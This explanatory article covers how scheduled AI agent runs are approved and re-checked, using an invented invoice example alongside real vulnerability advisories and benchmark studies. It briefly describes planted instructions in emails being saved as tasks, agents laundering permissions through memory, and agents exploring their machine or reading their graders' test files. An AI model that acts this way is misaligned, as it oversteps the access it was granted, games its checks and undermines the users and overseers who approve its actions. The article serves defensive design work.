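# Human approval and re-checking of scheduled AI agent actions

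## Scheduled agent runs and the points where a person can decide

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A language model by itself only produces text, so developers connect it to software that gives it an instruction and a list of tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a bank's payment interface. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or something stops it.

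Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. They distinguish chatbots from agents by what people ask for. People mostly ask a chatbot for answers, but they give an agent work with several steps, during which it can run commands and create or change files. The two categories overlap. In one week of June 2026, 21.9% of the turns in ChatGPT, nominally a chatbot, used at least one external tool.

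A scheduled agent run starts when a timer goes off, rather than as soon as a person types a request. The run is often unattended, meaning nobody is there to answer the agent's questions. The person who set up the task may have done so days or weeks earlier, under rules that no longer hold. So somebody has to work out when a person should decide about the agent's actions and how long that decision stays valid.

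### How a scheduler starts a run

A scheduler is the part of the system that stores an instruction and triggers it when it is due. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, a guide for developers who host agents with the company, describes a simple one. When a developer schedules a task, the software writes a database row containing an identifier, the name of the function to call, the data to pass to it, and the time of the next execution. At that time, an alarm starts the agent, and the software calls the function with the stored data. Because the row is in a database, the task survives a restart. The function can do anything a live user message could trigger, such as sending emails or writing to a database.

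In an invented example used from here on, a user at a company tells an agent on Monday to pay a supplier's 4,000-euro invoice at 02:00 on Friday. In a scheduler like Cloudflare's, the row for this task would hold the name of a payment function, the invoice details, and Friday's timestamp. It has no field for who allowed the payment or under which rule. A developer could add that information to the stored data, but the scheduler would only pass it along, and other software would have to check it.

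Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* covers agents that run on the company's own platform. The developer supplies a schedule, a time zone and an opening message, and names the agent and the environment it should run in. At each scheduled time, the platform opens a new session and the agent starts work on the opening message.

A run's fire time, when the scheduler starts it, can differ from the time the user typed. Anthropic shifts each start by up to 15% of the interval between runs, with a maximum of nine minutes, to spread the load on its servers. Free ChatGPT accounts get a window, such as morning or night, instead of an exact time. If a company changes a rule at 02:00, a run set for 02:00 could start before or after the change.

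### One-off, recurring and event-triggered tasks

The invoice payment is a one-off task, which runs only once. A recurring task runs repeatedly, usually on a schedule written in cron notation, a Unix convention with five fields for minute, hour, day of the month, month and weekday. For example, `0 8 * * 1-5` means 8 a.m. from Monday to Friday.

Some recurring tasks are just checks. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a "heartbeat" that fires every 30 minutes by default. As *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes it, the heartbeat prompts the agent to go through a checklist and raise anything that needs attention. If the agent answers with a set code for "nothing to report", the software suppresses the answer. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) notes that each heartbeat is a full agent turn and may use tools. An agent can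 therefore act during a check without anything appearing in the user's chat window.

An event-triggered task runs when something happens, such as the arrival of a new email or a proposed change to a program's code. Its runs are not strictly scheduled, but there is the same gap between the person's instruction and the agent's action. A task can also have both scheduled and event triggers. In its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic gives the example of a code-review task that runs every night, whenever a deployment script calls it, and on every new proposed change.

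These differences affect what a person can agree to in advance. The user who schedules the invoice payment knows which invoice they are approving, while a user who sets up a weekly payment run agrees to pay invoices that do not exist yet. With an email trigger, the user also does not know when the agent will act, and the sender, who may be a stranger, supplies part of the agent's input.

### How common scheduling became in 2026

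Scheduling reached ordinary users of the big AI products during 2026. In June, ChatGPT got a page for managing scheduled tasks (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*). The upgraded tool could run one-time and recurring tasks and watch a topic for news, but only for paying subscribers (Sood, 2026, *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day*). In August, the tool opened to free accounts, and paid accounts could now start tasks from events in Gmail, Slack or GitHub (Bonifacic, 2026, *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool*).

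OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists the current limits. Free users may have three active tasks, each running at most once a day. Pro subscribers may have 15, each running up to once an hour. Fifteen hourly tasks would produce 360 runs a day, far more than anyone would want to approve one at a time. Event-triggered tasks have a separate cap of 720 runs a day per user.

Anthropic put a similar tool for businesses, called scheduled deployments, into public beta on 9 June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026). An organisation can have up to 1,000 of these deployments. Some early uses named in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* look fairly harmless. Teams at the Japanese company Rakuten, for example, have agents turn spreadsheets into weekly or monthly reports. In other uses, agents contact people directly.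 The startup Ando has agents watch the channels of sales and hiring teams, follow up on next steps when they are due, and send meeting reminders.

The number of scheduled runs is much harder to determine, because launch dates and limits show only what people could do. Johnston and colleagues found that weekly users of Codex grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, though fewer than 1% of active individual users of the two products had used Codex in the preceding 28 days. Their measure of how long agents work excludes non-interactive turns, such as those in a batch script, so it cannot be used to count unattended work.

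### The instruction is fixed, the actions are not

A conventional scheduled job, such as a nightly backup, runs a script, and a person can read the script beforehand to see which commands it contains. Microsoft says that a scheduled task in its Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems, "isn't a cron job running a script". The user writes what should happen in plain language, and in every run the agent plans its approach afresh, queries data and reasons about what it finds.

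A user who saves the instruction "pay the supplier's invoice" on Monday has fixed only its wording. On Friday the agent still has to find the invoice, decide which bank details are right, pick an account to pay from and fill in the amount. If a corrected invoice or an email announcing that the supplier has changed banks arrives on Thursday, the same instruction could lead to a different payment, which the user could not have seen on Monday.

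*AgentSpy* (2026) compares records of what agents do on a computer and finds that repeated runs of one task generally resemble each other more than they resemble runs of another task. But human assessors also flagged activity unrelated to the task, such as agents exploring the machine they were running on, contacting irrelevant network services, or reading the test files that would grade their work. Knowing an agent's task is therefore not enough to know what it will do. The study used set tasks rather than overnight payments, so it provides little evidence of how often scheduled agents stray.

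Under Anthropic's rules for Claude Code, the agent treats the saved prompt as its assignment when a trigger fires. The trigger shows only that an authorised session on the user's account stored the prompt earlier, so the prompt "can't act as approval or consent" for what the agent does during the run. This seems right, but it leaves open where consent should come from. By default, the task can use and write to every outside service the user has connected, and the agent's actions there appear under the user's name.

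Not every scheduled job needs this freedom. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent system with four kinds of scheduled task, one of which sends a prewritten message without using a model. It recommends a full agent only for jobs that require reasoning, mainly to reduce cost and make the system more reliable. Following this advice can also make approval easier. If the payee, account and amount are all settled on Monday, an ordinary bank transfer with a future date would do, and a person could approve it in full.

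### Four moments

An effect is a lasting change that the agent makes outside itself, such as a payment, a message or a newly deployed version of a program. The commit is the moment the effect becomes lasting. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) places it at "the last point where the system can withhold it". The commit can come later than the agent's own action. If the company's payment software collects orders and releases them to the bank at 06:00, the invoice payment commits at 06:00, even though the agent pressed "pay" at 02:03.

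A policy is the set of machine-readable rules that determine whether the system allows an action, refuses it or sends it to a person. An action sent to a person waits at an approval gate until that person allows or refuses it.

| Moment | In the invoice example | What can be decided | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Monday, with the user at a desk | Whether the task should exist, which accounts and tools the agent may use, how much it may spend, whom to ask in case of doubt | The agent's actual steps, and the rules and facts that will hold on Friday |
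| Fire time | Friday, about 02:00 | Whether the run should start at all under the rules in force now | The exact payment the agent will propose |
| Approval | Whenever a person answers, perhaps at 08:30 | Whether this payee should get this sum from this account | Whether anything will change between the answer and the payment |
| Commit | The instant the payment can no longer be held back | Whether the payment goes out, usually by an automatic check | Whether the payment will turn out to have been a mistake |

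Approval is the only moment in the sequence without a fixed place. A user may give it on Monday, along with the instruction, or the policy may not require it. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT action that sends a message or changes outside data may need approval, in which case the task pauses until the user has reviewed it. A run that starts at 02:00 may therefore make its payment in the middle of the morning, or never.

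People are easiest to reach early in the timeline, when there is least to review. On Monday the user is present and attentive but can judge only a plan. Just before the commit, the system has the complete payment order, with payee, account and sum, but there may be only software available to check it at that hour.

The last two rows of the table are separate because an approved payment has not yet been made, and the approval can still be withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro gives an example in which an agent prepares to put a new version of a program into use with its owner's approval. The owner then withdraws the approval. The program, its destination and its specification have not changed, so a check of only those three things passes, and the service installs the new version against the owner's wishes. Security advisories for real agent products document related failures.

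### Wednesday

When the user schedules the payment on Monday, the company's policy lets an agent pay up to 5,000 euros without approval. On Wednesday the company lowers that limit to 3,000 euros, but nobody changes the scheduled task. At 02:00 on Friday the agent starts, finds the invoice and prepares to pay 4,000 euros.

Which limit should apply? The user followed the rules as they stood, and the supplier may be counting on the money. But no money has moved yet, and whoever lowered the limit presumably wanted somebody to look at payments of this size.

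Existing software applies changes to different settings at different times, so it offers no single convention to follow. Under Anthropic's scheduled deployments, a task keeps the version of the agent it was set up with until somebody updates it. A new spending cap applies only to runs that start after the change. If somebody replaces a stored password or key, a running session uses the new one the next time it needs it, according to Anthropic. A single run on Friday could combine an agent version from Monday, a spending cap from Wednesday and a key replaced two minutes ago. A payment limit could reasonably follow any of these patterns, so its designer has to choose one.

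The new limit also allows the payment if a person approves it, but it is unclear who should decide at 02:00. The user is probably asleep and may not be entitled to approve payments above the limit. Whoever lowered the limit may not know about this invoice. The agent has all the details, but letting it approve its own payment would defeat the purpose of requiring approval. The software could hold the payment until the office opens, but if the invoice is due on Friday, someone will be accountable for the delay.

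## What can change between scheduling and execution

Other things besides the lowered payment limit can change between Monday and Friday. The user who scheduled the invoice payment may have moved to another department, a manager may have withdrawn an approval, the supplier may have sent a corrected invoice, or the company may have switched the agent to a new model. None of these changes alters the row in the scheduler's database, so the run still starts at 02:00 on Friday, as scheduled on Monday.

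Programmers call this kind of fault a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) failure: software checks something, the thing changes, and the software acts as if the check still held. In the classic Unix version, a program confirms that a user may open the file at a certain path, then opens whatever is at that path, which by then may be a different file. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the path, which is only a name and can come to refer to another file. A person's approval can fail in the same way. An approval is stale if it was right when given but no longer covers the action at the commit.

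| What may differ | In the invoice example | What to look up again before the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | The limit has fallen from 5,000 to 3,000 euros | The rules in force now |
| The owner's own access | The user no longer works in finance | Whose account the run uses, and whether that person may still make such payments |
| The approval | A manager agreed on Monday and withdrew on Thursday | Whether the approval still stands |
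| The target | The supplier has replaced the invoice or changed banks | Whether payee, account and sum match what the person saw |
| The agent | It has a new model, another tool or a changed memory | Whether the permission covers the agent in its present form |

A shared budget can also shrink while the task waits, if other runs spend from it.

### The policy

OpenClaw, the personal agent with the half-hourly heartbeat, had a fault that closely matches the invoice problem. Its gateway, the program that coordinates an installation, sends actions to connected devices, called "nodes", and could queue an action to deliver later. According to GCVE's *OpenClaw may have stale policy enforcement for queued node actions* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the gateway did not check queued actions against the current policy when it delivered them. An owner could remove a command from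 the allowlist (the commands the agent may run), and a node could still receive that command if it was already queued.

The maintainers fixed this fault, which has a low severity rating, in version 2026.3.22. The gateway now checks each queued action against the current allowlist and declared commands at delivery. The maintainers also added a test for stale queue entries to catch the fault if it returns.

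The fix narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Santos-Grueiro, who includes the case in a collection of 17 fixed security advisories, points out that the check happens when the gateway delivers the action, while the lasting change happens later, when the node executes it. An owner could still tighten the policy between the two, though that gap is presumably much shorter than the wait in the queue. Closing it would require a check at the moment the change is committed.

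Checking permissions again when a scheduled action runs can still give the wrong answer if the system misreads the owner's rules. An owner can set an empty allowlist to forbid everything. Before version 2026.3.22, however, OpenClaw treated an empty list as if the owner had never set one, which restored permissions the owner had revoked, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35649* (2026).

Another OpenClaw fault could occur even when the rules stayed the same. Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes how the software sometimes recovered media files from its delivery queue without the details of which group's tool policy applied to them. Since version 2026.4.14, OpenClaw has stored those details with each queue entry, so recovered files go through the same policy checks as any others. The scheduler's row for the invoice payment also lacks such details, so software that checks the payment on Friday must first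 identify which department's rules apply.

### The owner's access

A scheduled run acts under somebody's identity. It may use the account of the person who set it up, or a token (a string of characters that software uses as a password). If that person leaves the company, an administrator should be able to block the account or token and stop every task that depends on it.

Software may not fully enforce an administrator's decision to block access. In several versions of GitLab, a platform where companies store and build their code, a blocked project access token could still reach private resources under certain conditions, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-9807*.

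An older GitLab fault allowed scheduled runs to use the wrong person's identity. GitLab lets users schedule pipelines, which are automated sequences of build and test jobs. Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-1460* (2022) records that GitLab did not authorise these scheduled pipelines correctly, so a malicious user could run one in the context of another user. The attacker needed high privileges, and the fault was rated only medium severity. Neither GitLab case involved an AI agent, but an agent also runs under a user's identity, so a fresh look-up on Friday does not help if the payment software looks up the wrong person.

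### An approval since withdrawn

Jenkins is an open-source server that teams use to build, test and release software. It runs builds from a script called a Jenkinsfile and can require approval of the script first. In November, Jenkins (2024) disclosed that one of its plugins did not check this approval when a user rebuilt an earlier run. Anyone with permission to start builds could therefore rebuild a run whose script had since lost its approval. The fault, CVE-2024-52550, did not affect scripts that had never been approved.

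The same advisory covers a similar vulnerability, CVE-2024-52551, in a plugin that lets users restart a build from a chosen stage. Jenkins rated both high severity. The fixed versions block rebuilding or restarting a build if its main script is unapproved.

Both faults involved running something again. Scheduled agents do this when they retry after an error, resume a session, or start the next run of a recurring task. A developer who checks approval only when a task first starts would probably repeat the Jenkins mistake. Refusals also need to last. OpenClaw's release notes include a one-line entry for a fix to "keep rejected approvals cancelled".

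### The target

A person usually approves a description of an action, and the thing described can change while the description stays the same. Three OpenClaw advisories in Santos-Grueiro's collection follow this pattern:

- A user approved a command that runs a script, and the text of the script changed before the command ran. OpenClaw now compares the script with a snapshot from the time of approval.
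- A user approved a command by name, and a change to the PATH setting, which tells the computer where to look for programs, made the same name start a different program. The fix checks that the name still leads to the approved one.
- A user approved a working directory, and the path turned out to be a link that now pointed to another directory. The fix checks that the working directory is not such a link.

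Monday's instruction to pay the invoice has the same problem as the script if a corrected invoice replaces the old file.

Sometimes the run itself changes the target. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests with LangChain, a framework for building agents, five models each put two changes to a ticket into a single message. A reviewer approved both changes while the ticket was at version 7. The first change created a new version, which ended the approval for the second under the test's rules, but LangChain still applied the second change in all five cases. Whether a reviewer would object depends on the changes, since two part-payments of the same invoice might be fine but two full payments would not.

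### The agent itself

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asks users to approve each MCP server, a program that gives the agent extra tools. The approval used to remain valid after the command in the server's settings was edited, so Cursor could run a command the user had never approved. Since version 1.3, Cursor has asked for approval again when the server's settings change.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, treat this as one case of a wider problem. A user grants permission to an agent with a particular memory, set of tools and task, and the agent can then change while the permission stays in place. They list six classes of change that can make an old permission stale:

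- control state: a new model, new instructions or skills, or an update to saved memory
- capability: a new tool, network access or password, or a tool that now works differently inside
- delegation: a new subagent that inherits the agent's access
- task phase: a move from drafting to sending, or from testing to deployment
- trust context: text from a web page, email or file that becomes a lasting influence on the agent
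- enforcement: a change to the approval rules, the logging or the isolated environment that made the permission safe.

The classes overlap, and a change in one does not always call for a new approval. A change in task phase is the easiest to miss, because the consequences can grow while the model, tools and settings stay the same. For example, an agent with permission to prepare Friday's payment order can move on to sending it without any change to the agent itself.

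Zhang and Zhang propose setting two limits on each permission when the user grants it. An effect ceiling, B, contains everything the agent may do under the permission. A transition envelope lists the kinds of change after which the permission remains valid. At any time *t*, the agent's active authority is Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B, which is the part of the authority proposed by the running system that lies within the ceiling. The system may freely reduce the agent's authority. It may also expand that authority within the ceiling if the agent meets conditions set in advance, such as passing a test, but only a new grant from the user can replace the ceiling.

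Suppose the user allows payments of up to 5,000 euros to this supplier, and the envelope permits memory updates but no change of model. If the company switches models on Wednesday, the permission is suspended on Friday, even though the 4,000-euro payment is under the limit. If the user had set only the payment limit, the permission would have carried over to the new model.

Zhang and Zhang also prove that no change in the agent can make its effects exceed the ceiling. The proof assumes that every protected action passes through a monitor the agent cannot alter, that the monitor never underestimates what an action will do, and that subagents get no more authority than the user granted. These conditions are demanding, and even when they hold, a payment below the ceiling may still not be the one the user wanted. They have not measured how often permissions go stale in this way or how often their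 scheme would interrupt harmless work.

The envelope is probably the difficult part in practice. A system could cancel a permission after any change to the agent's state, but Zhang and Zhang note that this rejects many harmless changes. For example, an agent that updates its memory at every heartbeat would lose Monday's permission within the hour. Checking only the list of tools is more convenient but misses changes to memory, task phase and safeguards.

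An agent can come to remember permissions that nobody gave, so its memory needs particular care. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested this by writing an agent's own log lines back into its history over three rounds, while a control received neutral text. The model that maintained the memory created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own lines, compared with 4 in the control. In nearly all the failures that came from such a line, the model had mistaken an escalation, a refusal or an order for a permission.

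Behaviour changed less than those records suggest. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points. Legitimate actions fell further, to 14.3 points below the control by the third round, and the final memories in the cybersecurity tasks contained fewer genuine permissions. Finance tasks were unaffected. An agent with a cluttered memory may therefore be more likely to skip a payment it should make than to make one it should not. Both errors are reasons to keep the record of who approved what outside the agent's memory.

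### Approvals that never covered the action

Something changed between approval and execution in only five of Santos-Grueiro's 17 advisories. These are the OpenClaw queue, the three OpenClaw targets and the Cursor settings entry. In the other 12, the approval never covered what the product executed, so the user would have had the same problem even after approving the action a second before it ran.

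Cursor's dialog for installing an MCP server showed the user a command but hid its arguments, the extra text that tells a command what to do. Other products recorded too little about what was approved. In OpenClaw, choosing "Allow Always" for one exact command also allowed the same program to run with other arguments. Claude Code could approve a plugin at one fixed version of its code and then load a branch that happened to have the same name.

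This matters for scheduled tasks because they often rely on standing permissions, which a person gives once to cover later actions. If the software recorded "may use the payment tool" when the user meant "may pay this supplier", the permission will pass a check at execution and the wrong payment will go through. In seven of the 17 cases, re-checking at execution would not have been enough, and the vendor's fix was to record more of the action or show more of it to the approver.

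Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each case needed a fixed version, an approval or policy, and a lasting effect outside its scope. The rules excluded forged approvals, errors in parsing commands and actions that ran without any approval. The collection also leaves out four disputable cases. An AI agent that independently applied the same rules agreed on 18 of 21 inclusion decisions, so the boundary of the collection is fairly clear but still open to some dispute.

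The collection shows that these faults occur in real products, but not how often, because nobody counted the approvals that worked. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, which may reflect how readily its maintainers publish faults as well as how many it has. The split of 12 to 5 is also not a reliable estimate for agents in general. Searching vulnerability databases for the TOCTOU label to find more cases would miss most of these, because vendors gave it to four of the five cases in which something changed and to none of the other 12.

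### What experiments have measured

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench, a test set for these failures. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a collection in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. They removed tasks about planted instructions and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, since a check followed by a use needs at least two, which left 66. They then reviewed the correct sequence of tool calls for each task by hand and found that in 56 of the 66, an early call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. This is a count of opportunities for failure, since a task qualifies even if nothing changes while the agent works.

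They tried three countermeasures. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The second countermeasure was a monitor meant to stop the agent when it used a risky pair of tools in sequence. GPT-4o had judged which pairs were risky from the tool descriptions, without seeing the user's request. The monitor caught only 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The third countermeasure fused risky pairs into single tools, which removed the model's reasoning step between check and use. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

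With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with a hand count of 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. The most likely explanation is that it includes only runs the monitor flagged, since a detector that catches 14% of 55 plans would flag about eight, which is 12% of 66. If so, the improvement is about three fewer flagged runs, and most vulnerable runs went undetected both before and after. The result for fusing tools is the most convincing of the three, but fusing works only within a run, so it can't combine an approval on Monday with a payment on Friday.

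Jiang and colleagues introduced changes in the seconds between an agent looking at a web page and clicking on it, using nine purpose-built test pages and five real websites. The layout moved, a value changed, or a one-time password or similar item expired. In one test, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. It saw a price of $500, which rose to $700 before the agent clicked.

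All ten open-source agents in the study failed on at least one type of change. Three handled layout changes because they select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. That method does not help when the price beside the button has changed, and none of the agents handled changed values or expired items.

The researchers then gave one of the agents a check that recorded changes to the page while the model was thinking and cancelled the action if it found a relevant change just before the click. The agent had failed all 14 cases without the check, but passed them all with it, in ten repetitions of each. A warning in the prompt to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. The page could still change in the roughly 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click, and harmless changes such as a refreshed advertisement could also stop the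 agent. The check alerts the user when it cancels an action, but the user may be asleep during a scheduled run, so the agent also needs instructions on what to do next.

Approvals can also become outdated without an attacker or a badly behaved website. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) simulated five systems that adjust themselves as conditions change, including a sensor network and an online marketplace. They took actions that a fixed rule allowed and applied the same rule again eight simulation steps later. The rule no longer allowed 3.4% to 24.7% of the actions, depending on the system. A step lasts a different amount of time in each system, so eight steps cannot be converted into a single number of hours.

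Shraga and colleagues also counted every verdict that changed, including refusals that would have become approvals. In two systems, the share of verdicts that changed was close to 48% after one step and barely moved afterwards. In the marketplace, it rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. The age of an approval is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it still holds. For example, a four-day-old approval to pay a fixed invoice may be more likely to still hold than a ten-second-old approval to buy at the current price.

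### Changes that do not matter

A system that stops for every change will often stop when the planned action is still safe. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this with 16 kinds of infrastructure work, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone a role. In one example, an agent plans to put a saved copy of some data into use because the copy has passed validation. Either an update to the audit record or a failed validation would raise the copy's version number from 17 to 18, but only the failed validation would make the plan unsafe.

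Researchers compared several checks on a real database, testing each against 1,600 harmless changes. A check that reacted to any change anywhere blocked the agent every time. A check on the version number of the relevant record blocked it 80% of the time. A check on the conditions for safety, such as whether validation had passed and the policy still allowed the action, never blocked it. All three stopped every unsafe change that the researchers had written conditions for.

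On this evidence, the payment software should compare the payee, account, sum and limit on Friday, and ignore a new phone number in the supplier's file. But such a check covers only the conditions someone thought to write down. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards outside their list, and the check missed all five. If nobody has written "the supplier's bank details must match those on the approved invoice", a change of bank on Thursday will not stop the payment.

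## What to authorise when the task is scheduled

On Monday the user can still write down the conditions to check on Friday, such as the supplier's bank details. But a scheduling tool may prompt only for an instruction and a time, and use default settings to determine whose account the run uses, what it can access, what it can do without approval, and when the permission ends.

### An instruction, a class of actions or one exact action

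A user who approves "pay the supplier's invoice" has approved an instruction, so something else has to decide whether the agent may take each step. Anthropic does not accept a stored prompt as consent, and mostly gives this job to a classifier. Runs on its cloud normally start in a mode where this second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the user. The user then mainly contributes the limits they set when scheduling the task, such as which services the run can use.

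A saved prompt can also let someone else decide part of what the agent does. Another program can start a Claude Code task and send text along with the trigger, such as an error report. The software labels this text as untrusted data and tells the agent not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt says to. A user who writes "pay whatever invoice arrives with the trigger" gives up much of that protection, because the sender chooses the payee and the amount.

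Approving a class of actions means granting a permission such as "may use the payment tool". This permission doesn't let the agent delete files, but it does let it pay any supplier any amount. Software can easily enforce it by comparing a tool's name with a list. Squirro's *Scheduled Tasks and Approvals*, part of the manual for a platform where companies run agents over their own documents, gives the example of a nightly task that emails a summary to a team. One rule refuses every mail tool whose name begins with `delete_`, and another makes the run wait for a person before it uses `send_email`. Neither rule checks who will receive the email.

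An exact action has every detail specified, such as the payee, account, sum and day of a payment. Approving it leaves open only whether the facts and rules will still be the same on Friday. For most agent tasks, nobody can approve an exact action at set-up because the agent has not yet worked out what the action will be. The invoice is an unusually easy case because it already lists the payee and the sum, so Monday's permission can come close to specifying the exact payment.

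### Whose account the run uses

In Squirro, every run acts as the user who created the task. It can reach only what that user can reach, and it stops producing useful results if the user loses access to the project. Claude Code's cloud tasks also run on their owner's accounts. If the owner's connection to GitHub lapses, the task skips its runs, and after 72 hours it turns itself off. An administrator can therefore disable the tasks a person left behind by removing that person's access, without finding each one.

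The run inherits the owner's privileges too, including exemptions from rules. Teams on GitHub can protect a branch of their code so that changes to it require a review. According to Anthropic, if the owner's GitHub access can bypass such a rule, so can the run. A finance director exempt from the company's payment limit might likewise pass that exemption on to an agent without deciding to.

The problem grows when other people can trigger the task. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an event trigger can use only the credentials of the agent's author. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* warns that people who use the agent may therefore reach data and systems they have no right to see. Copilot Studio also shows authors a warning about their credentials before they publish. Kiser's *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* lists triggers that run with the end user's credentials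 among Microsoft's updates for 2026. Tasks that use those triggers would no longer give users the author's access.

A company can also give scheduled tasks a machine account that belongs to no employee. The tasks then keep running when people change jobs, which is convenient for a nightly report but worrying for payments. The invoice payment should probably run on the user's own account, so that it stops if the user leaves finance on Wednesday. Somebody else ought to check the payment in that case.

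### Which tools it can reach

Claude Code gives a new task access to every connected service by default, so the user has to remove the ones it does not need. Restricting the task's network access does not remove them, because traffic to connected services goes through Anthropic's servers and those restrictions do not apply to it. A task limited to a handful of websites could still post in Slack.

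PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agents, removes tools before the run starts, so the model never receives them. A developer can write a deny-list of tools to remove or an allow-list of the only tools to keep. PraisonAI recommends the allow-list for sensitive work. One reason is that if the company adds a new payment tool next month, every task will get it except those with an allow-list.

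Both kinds of list can fail without warning. If a PraisonAI developer supplies a new deny-list, it replaces the built-in one, and the built-in protections are lost unless the developer merges the two. Squirro shortens tool names of more than 64 characters, so a rule that contains the full name never matches. If that rule was meant to block the tool, the tool stays available on whatever terms the server sets. It is worth testing that a task cannot do what it is forbidden to do, as well as that it does its job.

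### Standing permissions

Claude Code's desktop app lets users grant standing permissions during a trial run. Anthropic advises them to start a new task by hand, watch for permission prompts, and choose "always allow" for each one. Later runs skip most of those prompts, and users can review and revoke the saved permissions on the task's page.

A trial run lets users answer questions about things the agent actually tried to do, which is easier than imagining them. But it raises only the questions that come up that day. Next month the same tool may act on a different file or supplier, and a saved answer can cover more than the user had in mind, as happened with OpenClaw's "Allow Always" fault. Users also have a reason to click through every prompt, because the trial is meant to stop later runs from stalling. Some tasks can't be tried harmlessly. Starting the invoice task by hand on Monday would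 pay the invoice that day, unless the company has a test version of its payment system.

Tool developers can prevent standing permissions from covering an action. In Claude Code, they can mark a tool so that it prompts on every call and never offers "always allow". In Squirro, a server can mark a tool as needing approval, and no project rule can waive that requirement. This suits a payment tool, but every unattended run that uses the tool will have to wait for approval.

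By contrast, scheduled Codex tasks run without asking for approval if the organisation's policy allows it, according to OpenAI's *Automations*. Instead, a sandbox limits what the agent can access on the computer. In read-only mode, any attempt to change a file or use the network fails. With full access, the agent may do both without asking, and OpenAI warns of "elevated risk". Scheduled tasks use the user's default sandbox settings, so a user who chose full access for convenience while working at the computer also gives it to tasks that run when they are away. Administrators can forbid the setting that suppresses approval requests.

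It also matters who can grant a standing permission. In Squirro, only the project's configuration can waive approval for a tool on an external server. A task's own rules can tighten that configuration but not loosen it, so an employee who writes a task cannot give it more freedom than the people who run the project allowed. If two rules conflict, the stricter one applies. A payment system could work the same way, with the company setting the upper limit and the user choosing a lower one for this supplier.

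### When the permission ends

A one-off task in Claude Code turns itself off after it runs. Recurring tasks in an open Claude Code session expire after seven days, running one last time before they delete themselves. Anthropic says this limits how long a forgotten loop can run. A Squirro schedule can stop on a date but not after a set number of runs, so someone who wants to pay three instalments and stop has to work out the end date by hand.

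GitHub Agentic Workflows, a tool for running agents on code repositories, has a `stop-after` setting that gives a workflow a deadline. The deadline counts from when a developer first compiles the workflow into the form GitHub executes. Compiling it again does not move the deadline unless the developer asks for that, so routine maintenance cannot renew a trial that should have ended.

GitHub's *Ephemerals* specifies that no new runs start after the deadline, but runs in progress finish, so the deadline ends the schedule without cancelling permission for work already under way. If the invoice task had a deadline of 18:00 on Friday, a run that started at 17:55 could still pay at 18:10. If the user wants the permission to expire at 18:00, the time limit has to apply to the payment as well as to the start of the run.

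### Who may edit the task

Someone can change a saved task after the user has approved it. Claude Code's desktop app keeps each prompt in a text file on the user's computer, and an edit takes effect at the next run. Anyone who can write to that file could replace "summarise the invoices" with "pay the invoices", and the new instruction would presumably run with the approvals the user saved for the old one. Anthropic is stricter about tasks that edit themselves. A task can change its own prompt or schedule only if the user started it by hand and approves each change.

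According to GitHub, an edit to a workflow's instructions takes effect at the next run, but a change to its tools, permissions, triggers or network rules requires the developer to compile it again. Editing the instructions therefore can't add a tool, but it can change how the agent uses the ones it has, so a company that lets more people edit the instructions than the settings should limit what those tools can do.

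A fairer test is whether the edit widens the permission. Dakota, a payments company, lets customers remove a payee from an agent's spending mandate at any time, because this can only lower what the agent may spend. Customers can add a payee only if the mandate has a ceiling on total spending. Without one, each new payee would come with its own budget, so the agent could spend more in total even though nobody had raised any amount. Swapping one payee for another counts as an addition, because none of the new payee's budget has been spent. By the same logic, a user should be able to lower the 4,000 euros on Wednesday with one click, but should have to approve the task again to raise it.

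### Agents that schedule tasks

People often set up a task by asking an agent in a chat. Squirro allows this. Its built-in tools normally run without approval, but the agent must ask the person in the conversation for approval before it creates, changes, deletes or runs a task.

One reason for such a rule is that saving text can give it more authority. Claude Code treats content the agent reads during a run with caution, but treats a saved prompt as the agent's assignment. An agent can mistake instructions planted in an email or web page for its user's wishes. If it can save them as a task without asking, it will later receive them as an assignment when nobody is watching.

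Scheduling an action can also loosen the approval rules that apply to it. Codex may ask for approval while its user is present, then run the same work as a scheduled task without asking. OpenAI lets Codex create and update these tasks from a conversation or through "skills" (reusable packages of instructions). Agreeing to "do this tonight" may therefore mean agreeing to a different approval policy, so the request should make that clear and give the actual date. When a user asks Claude Code to do something "in one week", the agent works out the exact time and confirms it before saving the task.

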